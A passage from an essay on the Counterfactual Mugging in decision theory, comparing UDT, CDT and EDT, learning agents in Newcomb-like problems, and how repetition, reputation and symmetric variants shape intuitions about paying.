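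One reader objected that other worlds might punish whatever the lizards reward, so the effects would cancel out. Demski agreed the post had overstated the danger but thought the effects were unlikely to cancel exactly.

Demski proposes a condition called Eventual Learning as a remedy. Let P₀ be the prior and Pₜ the beliefs the agent would have at time t if it had updated on everything it had seen. At time t, the agent follows UDT but uses P_f(t) in place of P₀. f(t) may lag far behind t, but it must grow without limit, so everything the agent sees eventually enters the calculation.

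Suppose an agent always acts on the beliefs it held a year earlier. For the first 52 weeks of Demski's game, those beliefs date from before the toss, so the agent gives heads a probability of one half and pays. By week 53, its year-old beliefs include the fact that the coin landed tails, so it stops paying, having lost $5,200.

With fresh coins, the same agent never has to stop paying. Each week, its year-old beliefs give that week's coin an even chance, because the coin was tossed after those beliefs were formed. Once those beliefs also include how Omega works, the agent pays every time Omega asks. Demski wants this combination, since the post says that an agent should eventually learn to pay when the coins are independent.

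Eventual Learning does not guarantee this result, because an agent with no lag, for which f(t) = t, also satisfies the condition and refuses every request. So Demski has a slower rate of learning in mind. Demski offers the condition mainly to show that UDT can conflict with learning, and does not claim that every rational agent must satisfy it.

### Would such an agent rewrite itself?

In Demski's post, an imagined critic argues that an agent that updates is inconsistent over time and so has a motive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't update. The year-late agent shows how this could happen. Before the toss, with 2,600 weekly requests to come, its plan to stop after 52 payments is worth $257,400, while a plan to keep paying is worth $12,870,000. If the agent can rewrite itself so that it never stops paying, it should do so before the toss. It will still want to in week 10, because it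 is then still acting on beliefs from before the toss.

Demski replies in the dialogue that nobody had proved that UDT itself avoids this kind of self-modification. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves this for a version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once. The proof assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it produces, not on how the agent produces it. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. The two are therefore worth the same, so this version of UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself.

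The theorem strengthens the critic's case, but only as judged by the agent's own prior, and it does not show that the prior is any good. In the dialogue, Demski supposes that we are building an AI without knowing exactly what the human prior is, and asks whether the AI should act on a best guess and never update it. The critic says no, and imagines that we have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. In that case, the critic argues, the AI should learn which is right. Demski replies that we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior to use.

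A reader doubted that this escapes the problem, because Omega could just as well punish an agent for updating about its prior. Demski answered that an agent facing many offers could accept some of them, getting part of the gain from not updating without giving up too much if the coin lands tails.

UDT takes some evidence into account without any special rule. Demski and colleagues vary the mugging by letting you watch practice tosses of a coin whose bias you don't know. If Omega's payment on heads depends on what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, a UDT agent uses them to estimate the bias. At Nesov's stakes, it would pay unless the estimated chance of tails was above about 99%. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, a UDT agent ignores the ones it saw and pays.

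In the reused-coin game, the amount Omega pays you in week 100 if the coin landed heads depends on what you would do that week if it had landed tails. An agent using UDT therefore never has a reason to take the coin's result into account, however often Omega repeats it.

### Bargaining between heads and tails

Demski also suggests treating a policy as a bargain between the person you would be after heads and the person you would be after tails. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will make five offers on the same coin. You maximise the product of your two possible final sums instead of their average. This follows the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory for dividing gains between two parties. Here, each side gets $0 if they fail to agree.

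| Times you agree to pay | Final sum on heads | Final sum on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best policy is to pay twice and then refuse. Ordinary UDT, which averages the two sums, would pay all five times. Demski calls the analysis a toy, and it has little to do with learning. If Omega instead made one large offer that you could accept in part, you would also pay only part of the total. A reader who asked why the post focused on repetition may have had this in mind.

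The result also depends on what each side gets without an agreement. Demski's follow-up, *Geometric UDT* (2025), takes the policy an updating agent would choose as its fallback and maximises the product of each hypothesis's gain over that fallback. The essay applies this to an AI learning human values and does not return to the mugging. In the mugging, an updating agent refuses, so both sides start from $500, and any payment would leave the tails side with less. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, they cannot reach a bargain, and you refuse even the first request. But you always pay if a single hypothesis covers both results of a fair coin, because paying then gains $4,950 a week on average. The proposal therefore needs a principled way to divide the prior into hypotheses to settle this case.

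### A digit of pi

For readers who would still pay forever, Demski replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi. Omega picks a digit you don't know, asks you for $100 every week if the digit has one value, and would have paid you if it had the other. Before you calculate the digit, you may give each value a probability of one half, but unlike the result of a coin toss, the digit could not have been different.

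CDT treats this case like the reused coin, because once you know that the digit has the value on which you pay, you can't win a prize in any later week. UDT needs a starting probability for the other value, and it is harder to say where that should come from than with a coin. Demski and colleagues point out that the early beliefs of an agent with limited time to think can be almost arbitrary. An agent's beliefs before it finishes a calculation may therefore be a poor guide to what it should have committed to.

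Readers disagreed about this version too. One would pay every time for an ordinary coin but leaned towards never paying if a digit of pi replaced the coin, since a world with a different digit would contradict other things we know. Another suggested you might stop paying on the day you would have worked out the digit anyway.

Vanessa Kosoy, one of the founders of the infra-Bayesian approach described below, has proposed a type of agent that learns mathematical facts by running calculations, as a kind of thought experiment, before it acts. Kosoy requires the agent's average shortfall against the best available policy to shrink towards zero as it runs more of them. She expects this agent to refuse to pay if the mugging reuses one mathematical coin indefinitely, and to pay if it uses a new coin each time or switches coins every so many rounds. These rounds are stages in the agent's own computation,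 not weekly visits. Kosoy has yet to work out the exact conditions.

A review under Demski's post, apparently by Kosoy, recommends sticking to your prior about physical facts and learning about logical ones. On that view, it seems you would have to keep paying when the coin is an ordinary one, and could stop only in the pi version. The reviewer believes that Kosoy's condition implies something like Eventual Learning but has not proved it.

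### What trial and error teaches with fresh coins

Suppose Omega tosses a fresh coin and simulates you in every round, but nobody has told you the rules, so you can learn only by trial and error. The lesson you draw will depend on what you record.

One learner keeps an average score for each act in the situation "Omega has asked for $100". It loses $100 each time it pays and nothing each time it refuses. The $10,000 prizes arrive after heads, when the learner has no choice to make, so it never credits them to paying. After a few trials the scores are −100 for paying and 0 for refusing, and it settles on refusing. The prizes then stop, but its scores don't connect this with the change in its behaviour.

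Refusing still scores $100 more than paying when each act is also credited with later winnings. If Omega looks at the learner's settled policy, a single payment or refusal does not change any later prize, so the later winnings add the same amount to both scores.

Another learner compares the total earnings of whole policies. It pays whenever asked for ten rounds, then refuses whenever asked for the next ten. The paying rounds earn $49,500 on average and the refusing rounds earn nothing. Paying earns less than refusing only if the coin lands tails in all ten paying rounds, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so this learner soon settles on paying.

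With a track-record predictor, the first learner, which scores acts, can do well too. If it can see whether it is in good standing, and it credits each act with the rewards that come later, it will learn that refusing leads to rounds without prizes. With the forgiving Omega at d = 0.9, one refusal saves $100 but loses about $8,182 in later winnings. This learner makes the same choice as CDT in both cases, even though it never reasons about causes.

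With the reused coin, even the policy-scoring learner learns to refuse after tails, since paying for ten weeks costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated the same learner going through the weeks after tails. The simulated learner would also have learned to refuse, so the prizes would have stopped. Before the toss, an agent following UDT would count this as a serious loss. The learner never discovers the loss because it experiences only one side of the coin.

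### What Bell and colleagues proved

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves general results about act-scoring learners. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. An act-scoring, or value-based, learner estimates how much reward follows each action in each situation, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. The paper studies environments that respond to the learner's policy as well as its actions, as when other drivers cut off a self-driving car because they know it is cautious.

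A policy is ratifiable if every action it might take is the best one available, given that you are following that policy. Bell and colleagues' main result is that a value-based learner can settle only on ratifiable policies if its estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the highest-scoring actions.

Their version of Newcomb's problem shows how much reward a learner can lose this way. The predictor knows the learner's probability p of taking only the closed box, and puts 10 units of reward in that box with probability p. The other box always holds 5. Whatever p is, taking both boxes brings 5 more than taking only the closed one, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both. That policy earns 5 a round, while always taking only the closed box earns 10.

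The result carries over to the mugging, which Bell and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose you pay with probability p when asked, and Omega gives you the prize on heads with the same probability. Your policy earns $4,950p a round on average, so the best policy is always to pay. But once Omega has asked, refusing leaves you $100 better off than paying, whatever p is. Always refusing is therefore the only ratifiable policy, so it is the only one such a learner can settle on if it keeps trying both acts.

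A learner that stops experimenting can escape this. Bell and colleagues prove that it only has to meet a weaker condition, which is that all the actions it actually takes are equally good. Always paying meets this condition because it involves only one action. A learner that falsely believed from the start that refusing costs $500, and never tried refusing, could keep paying and collecting prizes, but only because it never corrected its mistake.

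The theorem does not guarantee that a learner settles on a policy. Every environment of this kind has a ratifiable policy if its rewards change smoothly with the learner's policy, but Bell and colleagues construct an environment in which a standard learner never reaches one. They also note that the result depends on how the predictor works. If it predicts the action itself with fixed accuracy, and the learner cannot randomise unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem, and a learner would find that taking one box is followed by more money. The same change would not teach the act-scoring learner to pay in the mugging, because paying after tails is never followed by a prize in the same round.

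The theorem does not apply to learners that score policies directly. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners settle on the policy with the highest average reward among those they consider. They also mention newer methods that predict a policy's value from the policy itself, but say it is not yet clear how practical these are.

### An infra-Bayesian experiment

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that compares policies in this way. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning for agents that cannot assign a sensible probability to every possibility. Where an agent has no basis for choosing probabilities, it picks the policy whose worst case is best.

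They tested the agent on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box holds $1 and the closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The predictor reads the agent's policy, and its accuracy varies from 50% (chance) to 100%. Taking only the closed box is the better policy when accuracy is above 55%. With a perfect predictor, it earns $10, while taking both boxes earns $1. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy at each level of accuracy.

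Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and they state that it had nothing to learn. Because it knew the rules, its caution about the worst case seems to have played no part. The result shows that an agent that compares whole policies takes one box when it knows that the predictor responds to its policy, as the calculation already implies.

Aryal and colleagues did not test the Counterfactual Mugging. They report good results on two other problems with predictors or copies, and the rest of their experiments involve choosing between arms of a slot machine. Their program handles only problems in which the agent's situation never changes, but a player in the mugging sees the coin before choosing.

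The infra-Bayesian update rule might matter after tails. When an ordinary Bayesian agent rules out a possibility, it drops that possibility from its calculations. The infra-Bayesian rule can carry forward the value that the possibility would have had, so that later choices stay consistent with earlier plans. Kosoy has claimed on theoretical grounds that infra-Bayesian agents learn to pay in a repeated mugging, where ordinary learners fail. The agent in the Newcomb experiment never used the update rule because it did not update its beliefs. Testing Kosoy's claim would require an agent that sees tails before deciding whether to pay.

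## How repetition changes the intuition, and what it shows about the one-off case

Some of Nesov's readers found paying easier to accept when they imagined Omega coming back or becoming a familiar part of life. This probably explains much of the appeal of the argument from later rounds. But a returning Omega changes several things at once, some of which have no counterpart in the one-off mugging.

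### Two comments and a claim about most people

In a one-sentence comment on Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader wrote that if the game is iterated, the decision to pay is "a lot less unintuitive". The reader didn't say whether Omega tosses the coin again or what it bases its predictions on, and didn't say that paying becomes correct.

The other reaction arose as readers raised the stakes. One supposed that Omega would have explained the secrets of friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had fallen the other way, and now asks you to murder 15 people. Another replaced the murders with blowing up the observable universe. Someone objected that at such stakes you are more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. In reply, a reader imagined a world where Omega is a known feature of the environment and has long kept promises of this kind. Picturing that world full of other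 people with similar dilemmas, this reader felt "substantially less uncomfortable" and concluded that part of what had seemed a purely ethical constraint was a social one.

That writer was probably Yudkowsky. The LessWrong wiki entry credits him with arguing that most people answer yes if Omega is "a regular aspect of the environment", which is close to the wording of the reply. If the claim comes from that reply, its basis is much weaker than the wiki suggests. The writer described one person's feelings about killing, and feelings about handing over $100 may be different. The entry cites no survey, and there doesn't seem to be one comparing people's answers with and without repetition.

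The two comments also describe different situations. In an iterated game, the same person meets Omega again, but in a world full of similar dilemmas, each person might meet Omega only once. Nobody's payment could then be an investment in their own later rounds, so if paying feels easier there too, something else must explain it.

### Beggars and gods

A repeated version of the problem is older than Nesov's post. One of his commenters pointed out that Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley, had come up with the same idea, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described in 2007. In von Korff's story, you wander the roads of ancient Greece and meet either a beggar or a god every day. You can give a beggar a penny. A god gives you a gold coin only if you would have given a penny to a beggar, had you met one instead.

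Easwaran thought that if you care only about yourself, it is intuitive to keep the penny when you meet a beggar. Giving seemed odd to him even though the meetings happen every day. This is also one person's reaction, but it counts against the idea that repetition by itself makes paying feel natural.

Von Korff added that if this were the only way to get food, people would see that the generous were doing well, and generosity would spread quickly. Whether people would see this depends on whom they compare. Over a year, generous people end up far richer than ungenerous ones, but among people who met a beggar this morning, those who kept their penny are a penny better off. The two trial-and-error learners in the previous section differed in the same way, since one scored whole policies and the other single acts. A society that copied its richest members would learn to give, even if nobody had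 shown that a particular penny brought its giver a gold coin.

### What a returning Omega adds

The most obvious thing repetition adds is that, if each round uses a fresh coin, a person who pays can expect to receive the $10,000 within a few rounds, whereas a person who has seen tails in the one-off mugging will never receive it.

One argument in Nesov's thread makes the one-off case feel more like the repeated one. If Omega walked up a moment from now and told you that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated you and you refused to pay, you would certainly wish you had been the sort of person who pays. Another reader rightly replied that this isn't the situation Nesov describes, because the coin has already landed and there is no repetition. The imagined visit adds a heads outcome you may still face, so anyone who finds the argument persuasive should check whether they would still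 pay if they knew that visit wouldn't happen.

Repetition can make paying feel worse when there is no prospect of a prize. Demski expected many people to feel this way when the same coin is reused.

#### Debts and reputation

Reputation may also influence the intuition. A commenter under Nesov's post described a lottery with a $10,000 prize and only two tickets left, one of which must win. You are out when the sellers come to your house, so your friend Bob spends $100 on a ticket for you. He picks the losing one and later asks for his money back. The commenter thought this was exactly analogous to the mugging.

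Several readers agreed that you should pay Bob, and one pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But another said that the $100 is an investment in a long-term relationship, which you don't have with Omega. Someone else wanted to encourage Bob to do similar favours in future. Both of these reasons are causal, so a follower of CDT can accept them.

Even if Bob were about to move abroad for good, many people would probably still feel that they owed him the money. He spent $100 on their behalf. Omega has spent nothing when the coin lands tails, so refusing to pay it leaves no one with a loss. One reader raised another difference by asking whether Bob, if he had won, would have given the prize only to someone who would have repaid him for a losing ticket. If not, your willingness to repay him doesn't affect whether you get the prize.

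#### Norms

If everyone in a society pays Omega, neighbours may disapprove of those who refuse. Avoiding their disapproval is a further causal benefit of paying, so paying is worthwhile under CDT if that benefit is worth more than $100 to you. A shared practice can also make an act feel less shocking without making it benefit you. The reply about murder seems to describe this second effect, since the writer mentions other people facing similar choices but no gain from joining them.

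#### Trust in Omega

A stranger who asks for $100 because of a coin you never saw is probably a fraud. Suppose that a fraction t of the people who offer this deal are genuine, and that the rest always say the coin landed tails. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average from a genuine offer and loses $100 to a fraud, so before any toss it is worthwhile when

4,950t > 100(1 − t)

which holds when t is above about 2%. If you have watched Omega hand over prizes for years, t is close to one.

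In a familiar world, you can also learn which behaviour predictors reward. One of Nesov's readers invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you are about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Committing to pay Omega gains you $4,950 on average if the box contains Omega and loses you $10,000 if it contains No-mega, so committing has the higher expected value if p is below about 33%. (A commenter who set the payment at a tenth of the prize, instead of a hundredth, got 9/29, or about 31%.) If Omega visits regularly and nobody has ever met No-mega, you have good reason to think that p is small.

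Trust carries over to the one-off case because Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest. Readers who refuse because they suspect a trick are not answering his question, and imagining an Omega they have dealt with before may help them do so. But trust only removes an objection to paying. A follower of CDT who trusts Omega completely still refuses after tails if no rounds remain.

### The long-run average

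Repetition also makes the outcome much more predictable. Suppose you always pay, Omega always predicts this correctly, and every round has a fresh coin. In a series of up to 100 rounds, one heads is enough to put you ahead, since you pay at most $9,900 in the other rounds. You end up behind only if every coin lands tails. For a series of N rounds, the chance that you end up ahead is therefore

1 − 1/2^N

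The standard deviation in the table measures how far results typically fall from the average. Each round's result is $5,050 above or below the average of $4,950, and the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Chance of being ahead | Average gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $4,950 | $5,050 |
| 2 | 75% | $9,900 | $7,142 |
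| 7 | 99.2% | $34,650 | $13,361 |
| 10 | 99.9% | $49,500 | $15,970 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | $495,000 | $50,500 |

After 100 rounds, more than 499 in 500 payers would have gained at least $350,000, while a person who always refuses would have gained nothing. It is easy to see why someone who imagines such a series wants to be a payer.

But the table compares paying every time with never paying, so it doesn't show what one payment adds. In the earlier comparison of plans, with ten rounds to come and a simulating Omega, someone who pays throughout has a 99.9% chance of finishing ahead. Someone who keeps today's $100 and binds themselves to pay from the next round on has the same chance.

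Risk is not the main obstacle to paying in a single round either. The difficulty begins after the toss, when the chance of winning has gone. Before the toss, even a cautious person should accept a half chance of losing $100 against a half chance of winning $10,000. Someone who values each doubling of their wealth equally would take that bet even if they had only $102.

Reusing one coin separates the average from this near-certainty of finishing ahead. If one toss governs 100 rounds, always paying still has an average value of $495,000 before the toss. But the standard deviation is now $505,000, because half of all payers gain $1,000,000 and the other half lose $10,000. The average is the same with fresh coins and a reused one, so it can't explain why you would happily pay in the first case but not in the second. UDT recommends paying in both because it uses the average calculated before the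 toss. An intuition that depends on almost certainly finishing ahead therefore gives little support to UDT's advice after a single tails, when the payer is certain to finish behind.

### Motives that a single meeting excludes

The track-record mugging violates Neal's condition that participants in a proper Newcomb problem have no motives involving future episodes. The condition also rules out wanting to affect what other participants receive or caring about the predictor's wealth.

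Applying this to the mugging removes most of the reasons readers gave for repaying Bob. Paying to invest in a relationship concerns later episodes. Paying so that other people keep getting good offers concerns other participants, and paying to avoid leaving someone out of pocket concerns the other party's wealth. Nesov's stipulation that you will never see Omega again removes only the first reason, but his broader rule that nothing else will happen differently also removes any effect on other participants.

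Neal remarks that the usual assumptions about the Prisoner's Dilemma and voting rule out most people's actual motives, and the same is true of the one-off Counterfactual Mugging. People learn how to treat requests for money from dealings with friends, shopkeepers and strangers who may talk to one another. Their sense that a reliable person pays may be sound in those dealings but poor evidence about a case from which Nesov deliberately removed reputation and later meetings.

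A familiar setting doesn't necessarily make people more willing to give up money. Neal hopes that describing realistic predictors, which rely on statistics about other people, will make it clear that you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But in the thread under Nesov's post, making Omega ordinary made its demands easier to accept. This may be because Neal's details explain how the predictor can be accurate even though your choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes, whereas the reply in Nesov's thread emphasizes Omega's long record of keeping its promises.

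### Leong's question and Demski's reply

In December 2019, Chris Leong asked on LessWrong why anyone should pay in the Counterfactual Mugging. Leong had no objection to committing to pay in future muggings and thought those cases were easy. For Leong, the hard case was a mugging you face now, after the coin has landed, with no earlier chance to commit.

Demski answered that any agent that understands Omega's offer has already been shaped by evolution, a designer or past experience, and that it is hard to draw a line between this preparation and thinking ahead. An agent that is still learning may refuse a few muggings before it settles on paying. Demski would not call those refusals irrational, since they may follow from what the agent believed at the start, but an agent clearly should not refuse forever.

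Leong pointed out that if you are only mugged once, this sounds like permission to refuse. Demski accepted this but added that any behaviour would be reasonable in a purely one-off case, because the agent has not yet had a chance to learn.

The rule against refusing forever permits a single refusal, so it doesn't count against someone who meets Omega once and refuses. It also permits early refusals in a long series. Someone who refuses in the first ten of 1,000 rounds and then always pays lowers their expected gain before the tosses from $4,950 to $4,900.50 a round. Over a million rounds, the same ten refusals lower it by about five cents a round. A standard based only on the long run therefore doesn't determine whether to pay in any particular round, including the present one.

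Demski's argument extended beyond repeated meetings with Omega. Demski argued that every game is one of a series, in the sense that an agent handles a new problem by generalising from similar ones. An agent can learn enough about the world to recognise a Counterfactual Mugging even if it has never faced one before. Leong replied that an agent might also learn the rules by watching others or from a reliable witness, and that we could study some repeated problems to understand learning without having to turn this one into a repeated problem.

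Leong's distinction seems right. Suppose a trustworthy friend has told you everything about Omega, including how it predicts. You now know everything a hundred rounds could have taught you, but that knowledge doesn't settle whether to count the $10,000 you would have received on heads.

#### Is the appeal to averages circular?

Demski also argued for paying without relying on later rounds. When we discuss decision theory, we are working out in advance how to act, and both results of the toss are still possible for us. Paying does better on average, so we should adopt a way of deciding that recommends paying, and keep to it if Omega ever asks.

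Leong thought this was circular, because the average already includes the heads outcome, and the question is whether you should take that outcome into account once you know it didn't happen. Demski disagreed, arguing that decision theory is meant to guide later choices and that the person doing the theory has not yet seen tails.

That answer works well for people who have thought about the problem before they meet Omega. They have a reason to adopt the policy now, even under CDT if Omega has not yet examined them. It is less convincing for the person in Nesov's story, who learns of the deal and its result at the same time. We assume the principle in dispute if we tell that person they should do what they would have committed to.

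Leong suggested replacing the money with a hand to test how far people would go. You must give up your hand now because your agreement to do so would have saved your life if the coin had fallen the other way. Keeping the hand would be very tempting. Demski compared this to giving up a hand to save someone who would take a similar risk for you, which can be a good deal even if you never discussed it with them. But the sacrifice in Demski's comparison benefits another living person, whereas in Leong's case it benefits only you, in a situation that never arose.

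### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

Leong accepted that you should pay but wanted a better argument for paying, and found one in a symmetric version of the mugging. According to the wiki's *Counterfactual Mugging*, Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it thought of this version independently. Omega tosses a coin, tells you how it landed and asks you for $100 either way. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

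| Your policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who always pays leaves with $9,900 however the coin falls, even without later rounds. A CDT player refuses on both sides, because once they have seen the coin, their payment can't change what Omega predicts about the other side. They are therefore certain to leave with nothing.

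This avoids Leong's charge of circularity, because the case for paying no longer depends on averaging a real outcome with one that didn't happen. The payer does better whichever outcome occurs. In the original mugging, a defender of refusing can say that, after tails, people who refuse are $100 richer than people who pay, but here people who never pay are $9,900 poorer than people who always do.

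A defender of CDT can still answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that refusing leaves you $100 better off whatever you would have done had the coin landed the other way. Someone who would pay only on tails collects the full $10,000 if the coin lands heads. The name of the problem fits, because your two possible selves are like two prisoners who each do better by defecting but do badly if both defect.

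#### Does it show that you should pay in the one-off mugging?

The symmetric version shows that you can lose money in a single meeting by ignoring how you would have behaved if the coin had fallen differently. But it doesn't follow that you should pay in Nesov's version, because EDT can recommend paying in the symmetric version and refusing in Nesov's. Suppose you have seen heads in the symmetric version, and let e be the amount by which paying now raises the probability that you would have paid on tails. Under EDT, paying is then worth 10,000e − 100 dollars, so EDT recommends it when e is above 0.01. You and your possible self on tails think in much the same way, so e could easily be that large. In Nesov's version, EDT recommends refusing after tails, since you already know that no prize is coming.

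EDT can therefore treat the two problems differently without contradicting itself. The wiki overlooks this when it says that every agent that updates on the coin receives nothing in the symmetric version. Leong dismissed as an unprincipled fudge the idea that people might care about counterfactuals only in cases that resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma. But EDT makes the same distinction using a general rule, since only the symmetric version makes your payment evidence about money you may still receive.

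One critic of the argument made a similar distinction. In the symmetric version, they said, you pay to benefit your present self, because your answer is logically tied to the prediction that earns you $10,000, so you don't have to care about a counterfactual self. In Nesov's mugging, helping that self is the only reason to pay. This objection is strong. The symmetric version is good evidence against CDT for anyone who judges a theory by how rich its followers become, but it gives you no reason to pay for a benefit you already know you can't receive.

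Leong later made the point starker in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what you would have done if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains all this, tells you the result and asks for $1. If it predicted that you would have refused, Omega does you $1 million of damage. Under CDT, you keep the dollar because the envelope is already sealed. Someone who would refuse whichever way the coin landed is sure to suffer the damage.

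Several readers were not persuaded. One said that the other outcome of the coin flip doesn't exist, so they didn't care what would have happened in it. Another answered that the prediction in the envelope does exist, and that a person who has just announced this attitude should expect the damage. A third wondered what the example should teach someone who already accepts that CDT does badly against predictors. They had a point, since such a person has already heard that one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem and hasn't changed their mind.

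Another reader argued that offering a prize is a kind of bribe, while threatening damage is extortion, and that it may be wise to give in to bribes but not to extortion. This brought repetition back in, because people known to accept bribes will receive more of them, and people known to pay extortionists will receive more threats. Leong agreed this was a good point, and asked readers to assume that no one would ever know, that refusing couldn't discourage Omega, and that Omega would never do anything like it again.
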